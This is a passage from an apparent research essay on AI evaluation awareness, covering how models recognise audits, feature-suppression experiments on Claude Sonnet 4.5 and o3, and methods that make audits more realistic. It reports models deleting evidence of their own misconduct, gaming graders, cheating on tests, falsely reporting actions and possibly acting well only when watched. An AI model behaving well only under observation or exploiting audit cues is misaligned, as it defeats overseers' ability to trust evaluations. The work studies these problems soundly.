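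Two of these features are directly relevant to distinguishing machine authorship from a test. One responds to machine-generated text, and the other to fake or suspicious content. The table gives each feature's rank by increase in activity.

| Feature | Invented temptations | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1st | 5th | 1st | 3rd |
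| Machine-generated text | 9th | 1st | 8th | Not in top ten |

The different rankings suggest that Sonnet 4.5 represents "machine-made" and "fake" at least partly separately. But the machine-text feature also responds to boilerplate and nonsense, and it makes the model more likely to write "lorem", from the standard placeholder text, so it isn't specific to AI authorship.

The researchers then suppressed 14 directions in the model's activity, one at a time:

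$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activity at a token, $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Ten of the directions were features like those in the table. The other four came from pairs of prompts. One, for example, was the activity after "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activity after "The following is a real scenario".

| Tests | Mentions a test, normally | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, with a direction suppressed |
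|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing any of the 14 directions reduced how often Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test on the invented temptations. One of the 14 was the machine-text feature, so this is the most direct evidence here that representing text as machine-made contributes to suspecting a test. It isn't conclusive, because that feature also responds to other things. Suppressing ten random features also reduced these mentions, though by less.

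The effect on actions is real but fairly small. Finding no misaligned actions in 100 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so many of the smaller increases could be chance. The largest, 8% to 9%, is less likely to be chance because the random features produced no misaligned actions, but it is probably an overestimate because it is the highest of 14 results. The older Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions about 11% of the time on the same prompts without any interference.

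In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 worked for a company and had a chance to delete evidence of its own misconduct. It normally refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed the direction that distinguishes testing from conversation, it deleted the files. This suggests that it had refused partly because it suspected a test, though Anthropic notes that the change may simply have made the model reason less well.

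The researchers also repeated the experiment in 50 automated audits, where suppressing either the suspicion feature or the direction for fictional scenarios increased several kinds of bad behaviour. In most cases, the model complied with harmful instructions or went along with scenarios that led it towards harm, rather than pursuing harmful aims of its own.

That pattern has two possible explanations. The model may behave better because it detects signs that researchers are watching, or the same internal activity may help it recognise harmful requests. According to the system card passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppression again modestly increased that model's cooperation with misuse. Anthropic raised the second explanation, suggesting that checking whether a request is a test might simply be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the check would help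 with real users too.

thezvi remarks that this shouldn't be too hard to test, and that seems right. A developer could take real attempts at misuse, check that the model doesn't mistake them for tests, and suppress the same directions. If the model became more cooperative, the directions would carry some general suspicion of misuse. If nothing changed, the belief that it was in a test would be the better explanation for the audit results.

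Attempts to do the same with o3 gave more confusing results. Another note in the OpenAI version of the metagaming post describes steering o3 with contrasting prompts about evaluation and deployment, a method from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. This made o3 more aligned on some evaluations and less aligned on others, and in some cases steering in either direction removed the misaligned actions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya conclude that "evaluation or deployment" isn't the distinction o3 uses, which fits its tendency to treat training, tests and scores as much the same thing.

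Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity seems largely to distinguish evaluations from real use. So far, Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour. A Claude model's belief that it is being tested therefore seems to explain some of its good behaviour in some scenarios, but not most of it.

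### What would show a model of an opponent

Believing that a task is a trick still falls short of modelling an adaptive opponent, level 5 in the earlier scale. Three kinds of behaviour would suggest that a solver represents one:

- It predicts the task-writer's next move, including how that move depends on its own answers.
- It changes its strategy after a repeated trick, and does so more for the author who used the trick than for others.
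- It responds differently to the same task when it believes that the author wants to help.

An exchange in Anthropic's system card comes closest to recognising a test. In an audit about political opinions, the auditor played a user who stated a strong view, received a nuanced reply and immediately switched to the opposite view. The third time this happened, Sonnet 4.5 interrupted the conversation to describe the pattern. It wrote that people don't change their minds this way and that it thought the user was testing it, then suggested several possible reasons for the test.

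The model did much more than notice odd prose: it used the history of the conversation, attributed a purpose to the other party and changed its own response. But it detected the auditor because the auditor kept doing the same thing instead of adapting. The model also made no prediction, and there was no second user it could have continued to trust. Anthropic says that in such cases the model often noted a test of some sort, as it might with an adversarial user, without identifying a formal safety evaluation.

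A prediction test could use the false-comment puzzle from earlier. Show the solver six puzzles by the same proposer, each with a false comment, along with the solver's supposed answers. In one version of this history, the solver fell for every false comment. In the other, it caught them all. Then ask whether the next trap will be in a comment or somewhere else. These results are invented:

| Type of solver | Expects another false comment after falling for six | Expects another false comment after catching six |
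|---|---|---|
| Extends the pattern | 80% | 80% |
| Expects the author to adapt | 85% | 35% |

The puzzles are identical in both histories, so a solver that only extends the pattern should make the same prediction after each. A solver that expects the proposer to learn from failure should predict a different trap after the false comments stop working. The researcher would also have to check that the solver doesn't just predict more traps of every kind after doing badly.

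Testing for a change of strategy requires at least two authors. Suppose author A's last three comments were false and author B's were true. A solver that has become generally wary would check both authors' next comments more carefully, while one that keeps track of authors would check A's more than B's. Swapping the names on identical puzzles would show whether the solver is responding to the author or to differences between the puzzles.

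The third behaviour is the hardest to test with a prompt. A researcher could tell the solver that the author earns points when the solver fails, or when it succeeds, and measure how often the solver trusts the same comment in each case. But the solver may distrust what it is told. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which a model called a stated grader preference a trap and did what OpenAI's leadership wanted instead. They chose their examples by hand, so it isn't clear how common this is, but the response looks more like suspicion of whoever set the test than obedience to a grader.

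Their document method could avoid the problem. One copy of the solver would train on documents that describe the proposer as a helpful teacher, and another on documents that describe it as a rival. If the copy that expected a rival checked comments more often on the same puzzles, its beliefs about the author would be affecting its behaviour. The documents would have to avoid mentioning false comments, or the copy might only have learned that comments are unreliable.

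Positive results would mainly show what a solver can do, because a solver that sees no history, as in *R-Zero*, could rarely use such an ability.

### Wariness or inference

Much of the evidence about tricks and tests fits a simpler explanation, that training has made models wary of certain kinds of scenario. Anthropic expects that Sonnet 4.5's suspicion came partly from safety training on behaviours broadly similar to those in its tests. Over 80% of responses to the invented temptations mentioned a test, and those temptations closely resembled scenarios from that training. A model could learn to write "this seems to be a test" whenever it sees an unguarded file and a motive to delete it, without inferring who put the file there.

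The weak reasons Sonnet 4.5 gave in the collusion audit also fit this explanation. It may have become suspicious first and then listed whatever features of the scenario were available as reasons.

If a model reasons about who wrote a task and why, new information about that author should change its behaviour even when the task stays the same, whereas a fixed habit should not respond to such information. The late o3 checkpoint meets this standard for inference about graders, because beliefs about the grader changed its behaviour on identical tasks. The exchange about political opinions is some evidence of inference about a user, but it is a single transcript with no comparison.

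Self-play seems more likely to make a solver wary than to teach it to represent a proposer, because a habit such as checking comments doesn't require that representation. The solver also has little reason to learn how its opponent adapts, because it isn't rewarded for predicting the next task.

The training stage in which o3's metagaming increased resembles self-play in that both use reinforcement learning to improve a model's capabilities. On engineering tasks, o3 never wrote that its alignment was being tested, but it did reason more about how it would be graded. A large solver trained on code puzzles might likewise start to reason about hidden tests long before it reasoned about the puzzle's author. The small solvers in published self-play experiments may not reason about hidden tests at all.

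## Removing the traces and checking what changes

If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, removing the signs of a test should change its behaviour. Researchers have tried this in audits. Some methods improve the material the auditor invents, while others replace it with real material. At the extreme, the auditor only adds a few turns to a real coding session.

### Editing what the auditor writes

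In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the auditor still writes the whole scenario, but a second model, the realism classifier, checks each move before it reaches the target and sends it back for a rewrite if it looks implausible. Anthropic also revised the seed instructions by hand. They now name particular people and places, which leaves the auditor less to invent, and no longer suggest that nobody is watching. The target's chances to misbehave also come later and are less obvious.

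The classifier has to remove cues that come from the environment but keep those the task needs, such as an agent's unusual access to secrets. Anthropic acknowledges that the boundary isn't always clear and that the classifier sometimes intervenes too much or too little.

On Claude models, the median drop in verbalised evaluation awareness was 21.7% with the new seeds alone, 37.2% with the classifier alone and 47.3% with both. These are relative drops, so a model that mentioned a test in 20% of audits would, with both measures, mention one in about 10.5%. The combined drop is close to the 51% expected if the two measures worked independently, so they seem to address largely different problems. The method adds only one model call per move, plus any rewrites.

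However, Anthropic had no concrete evidence that unspoken recognition also fell. A later test suggests it may not have fallen much, at least for newer models. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used the same kind of filter in coding audits of GPT-5.5, the realism win rate stayed at 1% or below.

Their own method, critique refinement, also leaves the whole scenario to the auditor, but revises each move far more thoroughly:

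1. The auditor drafts its next move, such as a user message or a tool result.
2. A copy of the target reads the conversation so far and the draft, and suggests how to make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. A copy of the target compares the two versions and keeps the more realistic one.

In the main experiments, the auditor started with four drafts, each draft went through steps 2 to 4 twice, and a knockout selected one of the four winners. If every step takes one model call, each move takes 31 calls instead of one. In total, this used roughly as much compute as running an ordinary audit for 235 turns instead of 30.

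| Target and judge | Win rate, standard audit | Win rate, critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

These are large relative gains, but even Sonnet 4.6 still identified the audit in 74% of pairs.

Extra rounds of criticism helped much more than extra drafts. On a subset of 50 scenarios, 16 rounds on a single draft raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 34%, while choosing the best of up to eight drafts without any criticism barely changed it. This suggests that the auditor repeats most of the giveaways in every draft until they are pointed out. If they were occasional slips, one of the eight drafts should often have avoided them.

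### Surrounding the auditor with real material

Souly and colleagues gave the target a fixed set of tools instead of letting the auditor design them. They inspected the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to its model, and built an imitation of Claude Code with those tools and a detailed system prompt. The auditor still wrote the user's messages and the tool results. In 74% of comparisons on sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the transcript from standard Petri more test-like than the one from the imitation.

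This scaffold also produced the near-chance results on ordinary coding tasks mentioned earlier. It couldn't disguise the sabotage scenarios, because requests to tamper with safety research are rare however closely the scaffold imitates Claude Code.

Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, with an index and tools for copying material into the audit. They tried it on five debugging scenarios, each with a real bug and a test with a condition that no code could satisfy. The user asks the target not to change the tests, and changing them counts as cheating.

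Across 50 audits, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Some of the codebases fitted the scenarios closely, such as a real bug from the plotting library Matplotlib for the plotting scenario. The win rate was only slightly lower with less relevant codebases, though the auditor was more likely to ignore them and make up its own. The main drawback is having to collect the library of codebases by hand.

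The library helped far less in a scenario where the target learns that a newer model is about to replace it and can block its own shutdown. The premise itself seems to have been the main giveaway. The win rate stayed near zero with the original seed, even with the library. Rewriting the seed in more realistic detail raised it to 15.0% without the library and 19.3% with it.

A less prominent experiment is more relevant to self-play because the judge, like a self-play solver, had a single piece of model-written text to go on. It saw only the opening message of each conversation, so it couldn't rely on contradictory tool results or an odd system prompt. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a file of real messages from chat users in unusual or vulnerable situations, and told it to draw on them when writing its own. The file didn't make the auditor's messages substantially more convincing to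 the judge.

DISH, the method behind the Petri Dish extension, intercepts the requests that a real coding product sends to the target. The auditor supplies only the user's messages and the tool results. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested it on 12 coding scenarios and a reworded version of each. The win rate rose from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. Three other models gained one or two percentage points, which could be chance.

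Adding critique refinement to DISH gave the highest win rate for every target, including 9% for GPT-5.5. It also greatly reduced mentions of a test, which DISH alone hardly affected. But when the auditor re-created ordinary tasks from real coding sessions, the combination didn't reliably beat the better single method. Both methods may remove some of the same cues in that setting, though Ahlqvist and colleagues say the reason is unclear.

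### Starting from a real session

Continuation audits require the least writing from the auditor. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* starts with real coding sessions that developers shared publicly. A model picks a natural place to cut each session. The auditor then plays the user and the tools for at most three more exchanges, steering the session towards a temptation such as a colleague's login details in a nearby file. The behaviour judges score only what the target does after the cut.

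The researchers ran 900 audits, one for each combination of 100 sessions, three scenarios and three targets. They measured the win rate on the 90 audits that continued ten of the sessions. These audits scored 0.42 and the original sessions scored 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −0.040 to +0.015. Audits that the same auditor built from scratch scored 0.29. No target stated outright in any of the 900 audits that it was in a test, but in five audits the target seemed unsure. In one of those five, Kimi K3 remarked that a file's identifying code looked like a "fake mocked value".

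This is the most impressive realism result, but it partly reflects the design. The judge read the real opening of each session along with the auditor's few additions, which gave the audit an advantage over one built from scratch. Which session the audit continued accounted for 92% of the variation in win rates. A stricter test would show the judge the same opening twice, once with the auditor's continuation and once with what really happened next.

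The real sessions also contain plenty of machine-written text, since all of them came from Claude Code and the researchers chose sessions in which the agent had written all of the code. The method therefore reduces the traces of an auditor without removing those of machine authorship. It also introduces a mismatch, because none of the three targets was a Claude model and each had to continue a conversation in which another model had written its earlier replies. A target might detect this mismatch, but the scan for evaluation awareness didn't cover it.

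Ahlqvist and colleagues mention an OpenAI method that needs no auditor. It takes the opening of a real user conversation and has a new model write the next reply. Models then mention tests about as often as they do in real use. But the method only covers situations that users have already brought up, and many of the most worrying ones may never have occurred.

### When the target helps to write its own test

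In critique refinement, copies of the target criticise each move, choose the winner and afterwards measure how realistic the audit is. The process therefore favours what the target rates as realistic, which may differ from real use. The other methods mostly avoid this weakness.

In an alternative version of the method, 11 rounds of criticism raised the win rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 83%. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so Haiku was rating the audits as more lifelike than the real conversations. The later rounds were presumably fitting the audits to what Haiku rated as lifelike rather than to real use.

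Criticism can remove only the cues that the model mentions. The comparison in step 4 can also remove cues that influence the model's choice but that it doesn't mention. Neither step would remove a cue that affects the target's behaviour but not its judgement of realism.

The same experiment shows that a model can stop voicing suspicion while the audit remains easy to recognise. For Claude Opus 4.7, the score for verbalised evaluation awareness fell from 0.19 to below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the win rate rose only from 3% to 11%. A copy of the model could still pick out 89% of the audits when asked.

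Kissane and colleagues tried using the target's remarks directly to decide which messages to keep. They told the auditor to go back and rewrite its message whenever the target mentioned a test. Mentions became rarer in the final version of the conversation, but the researchers lost enthusiasm for the method and abandoned it. One problem is that the target may not mention a test on the second attempt just by chance, and the auditor would then keep the new message even if it was no more realistic.

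A target that wanted to behave well only in tests could also abuse its role, because its copies could recommend changes that mark the conversation as an audit. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no such reasoning and expect they could detect it in current models, but didn't investigate. The simplest precaution is to assess the finished audits with a capable judge that comes from another model family and had no part in choosing the moves. That would also help show whether the gains extend beyond the target's own judgement of realism.

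### Whether behaviour changed

More realistic audits haven't had a consistent effect on behaviour. In the debugging scenarios, Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more, with wide margins of error. With 50 audits in each condition, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points could easily go undetected. The judge still identified about two thirds of the improved audits, and if the target could do the same, we might expect little change in its behaviour.

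Critique refinement did change the results. Petri's judge gives each audit an overall score for concerning behaviour. This score rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5. On the subset of 50 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.23 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Ahlqvist and colleagues' comparison of the transcripts suggests that the three models behaved differently because the refined audits presented different situations. Harmful requests became less obvious and took longer to appear, and users applied less pressure. The audits also became longer, and the share that reached the 30-turn limit rose from 6% to 46% for Opus 4.8 and from 18% to 72% for GPT-5.5. This explanation is simpler than the idea that the models had been hiding bad behaviour because they recognised the tests, although Ahlqvist and colleagues say in an appendix on the alternative version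 of the method that such changes indicate an effect of evaluation awareness.

In one scenario, the target monitors pollution at a power station and can alert the regulator. In the standard version, GPT-5.5 finds emissions above the limit and evidence that managers have reported false figures. It alerts the regulator, obeys a director's order to stand down, and then sends a second alert when it learns that another false report is due in an hour. In the refined version, emissions stay within the limit, nobody orders the model to stand down, and the plant manager is available. GPT-5.5 raises a single alert through the approved channel and leaves the remaining decisions to management.

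The refined version is more believable, and GPT-5.5 acts less drastically in it. But the refined version also gives GPT-5.5 much less reason to act drastically, so comparing the two versions provides little evidence about whether it recognised the first as a test.

The same problem affects the models that got worse. In another scenario, the target is a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. This is explicit in the standard version, and Sonnet 4.6 refuses every request. In the refined version, the instructions read like those of an ordinary online shop, and the customer asks for sellers with good reviews. Sonnet 4.6 searches the listings and ranks the sellers, then stops a turn later and admits that it should have refused at the start. It may have been less suspicious that it was being tested, or it may just have taken longer to notice the harm.

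For Opus 4.8, part of the increase came from false reports about its own work. In one case it told a director that a notice had gone to two people, although it had no way to send email. The standard audits were often too short and had too few tools for this kind of mistake to occur.

Some audits also drifted from their seeds. Petri's judge rated how closely the auditor followed its instructions, and for GPT-5.5 the score fell from 0.88 to 0.73. The cause was GPT-5.5's advice as critic, which mentioned the seed's purpose in only 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 replaced it as critic, the auditor followed the seeds much more closely again. The realism gains and GPT-5.5's fall in concerning behaviour remained in the audits that kept to their seeds, so drift doesn't explain the main results, though an audit can follow its seed and still weaken the temptation.

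Other methods have had similar side effects. After the changes in *Petri 2.0*, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some targets had probably missed or ignored the opportunity to act, which now came later and among more routine material. In some continuation audits, the target never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's login details. A low rate of misbehaviour in such audits therefore partly reflects how often targets didn't notice the opportunity to misbehave.

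### Separating recognition from the scenario

Rewriting an audit to be more realistic can make the target less likely to recognise it as a test, but it can also change what the target has to decide. Comparing the target's behaviour in the original audit and the rewrite measures the combined effect of both changes.

To separate them, a researcher could put a cue back into the refined audit that has nothing to do with the temptation, such as a date that is two years old or an obviously fake file identifier. If $B$ is the rate of misbehaviour, the total change splits into two parts:

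$$B_{\text{refined}} - B_{\text{original}} = (B_{\text{refined}} - B_{\text{cue}}) + (B_{\text{cue}} - B_{\text{original}})$$

The first bracket estimates the effect of recognition, because only the cue differs. The second estimates the effect of the changed scenario. Here are some invented results:

| Version of the audit | Realism win rate | Target misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 15% |
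| Refined | 26% | 30% |
| Refined, with a cue put back | 10% | 28% |

Misbehaviour rose by 15 points, but restoring the cue reduced it by only 2. The other 13 points would come from the changes to the scenario. If the cue had brought misbehaviour back to 15%, recognition would be the better explanation.

The cue has to restore recognition, and the win rate gives a rough check of whether it does. The cue could also affect the target in other ways, such as by making the whole file seem unreliable, so the researcher should try several unrelated cues. The researcher could also remove a similar cue from the original audit and change nothing else. Recognition might matter more in a crude scenario than in a subtle one, in which case the two estimates would differ.

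Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, a method that leaves the text unchanged. But it may also impair the model's reasoning, so results from both this method and editing the text would be more convincing than results from either alone.

### What carries over to self-play

Most of these remedies replace parts of an audit, and self-play tasks don't have those parts. The closest equivalents for self-play are basing tasks on real documents, using several proposers and paraphrasing the tasks. Their effects on recognition are mostly unknown.

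In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), one model both writes and answers questions based on real documents. As proposer, it reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 web documents, then writes a question and takes the answer from the passage. As solver, it sees only the question. With the documents, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 43.9% on maths and reasoning benchmarks, compared with 40.7% without them.

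These scores show that the documents helped the model learn, but Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the solver recognised the proposer's questions. Real documents should make the topics more varied, but the proposer still writes the questions. The strategic traces also remain, because the proposer still gets the highest reward when the solver succeeds half the time.

Changes meant to remove traces can even add a new one. In one sample question, an alien moon is the same size as ours and its star is the same size as our Sun. The solver has to use the geometry of an eclipse to work out how far away the star is. The correct option is 149,600,000 km, which is the distance from the Earth to the Sun and appears in the source passage. A solver could do well on such questions by choosing whichever option it remembers as a real-world fact.

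A result from Liu and colleagues would also be worth following up with a crossed test. They saved the proposer from step 200 of training and gave its questions to later versions of the solver. The solver's success rate on these questions rose from 55% to 85% by step 640. Over all of training, average benchmark scores for the four models they tested rose by only 6 to 12 points. The solver may have learned something specific to its proposer's questions or remembered facts from the documents, or the questions may have been easier to improve on than the benchmarks.

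*SPICE* also includes a comparison in which a fixed 32-billion-parameter model writes all the questions. The solvers improved with this outside proposer too. Their average benchmark scores were higher than with *R-Zero* for two of the four models and lower for the other two. The comparison tests replacing the proposer but not mixing several, and the researchers again measured only reasoning.

Mixing proposers should make any one author's habits less useful, but it can also give the solver a reason to tell authors apart. Take the earlier example in which proposer A's comments are right 90% of the time, proposer B's are right half the time, and the solver gets 60% of puzzles right by tracing the code. With equal numbers of puzzles from each:

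| What the solver does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Traces all the code | 60% |
| Trusts all the comments | 70% |
| Trusts A's comments and traces B's code | 75% |

Trusting every comment still beats tracing everything, and would until A's share of the puzzles fell below a quarter. The solver does best by treating the two authors differently, which it would never have a reason to do with only one proposer. It could do this by responding to some feature that distinguishes their puzzles, without knowing who A and B are. The systems of Zhao, Huang, Kuba, Liu and their colleagues each use one proposer at a time, so their results can't show whether solvers learn to do this.

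Paraphrasing could remove that feature. A separate model would rewrite every task in the same style. The rewriter would leave its own traces, but they would be the same in A's tasks and B's. But traces of strategy would survive. For example, the question about chickens and rabbits would still lead to the same two equations as the one about cars and motorbikes.

Most of the evidence on recognition concerns paraphrasing, but all of it is indirect. In most of the comparisons Barkhordar and Thapa re-tested, assistants could no longer pick out their own programs after similar edits, although a trained classifier usually still could. The programs were solutions rather than tasks, and the assistants had not trained on a proposer's puzzles. A solver that had trained on thousands of those puzzles might respond to whatever the classifier used.

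Rewriting can also harm training, as removing comments seems to have done in *Absolute Zero*. Paraphrasing only the test puzzles at first would be safer, because it leaves the training loop unchanged.

For code, such a test avoids the main problem with the audits. A researcher can rename the variables, reword the comments without changing their meaning, and run both versions to confirm that they return the same output. The solver then faces the same problem with different traces. If its success rate falls on the paraphrased version, but an equally skilled solver trained with another proposer does as well as before, the first solver must have been relying on its own proposer's way of writing.
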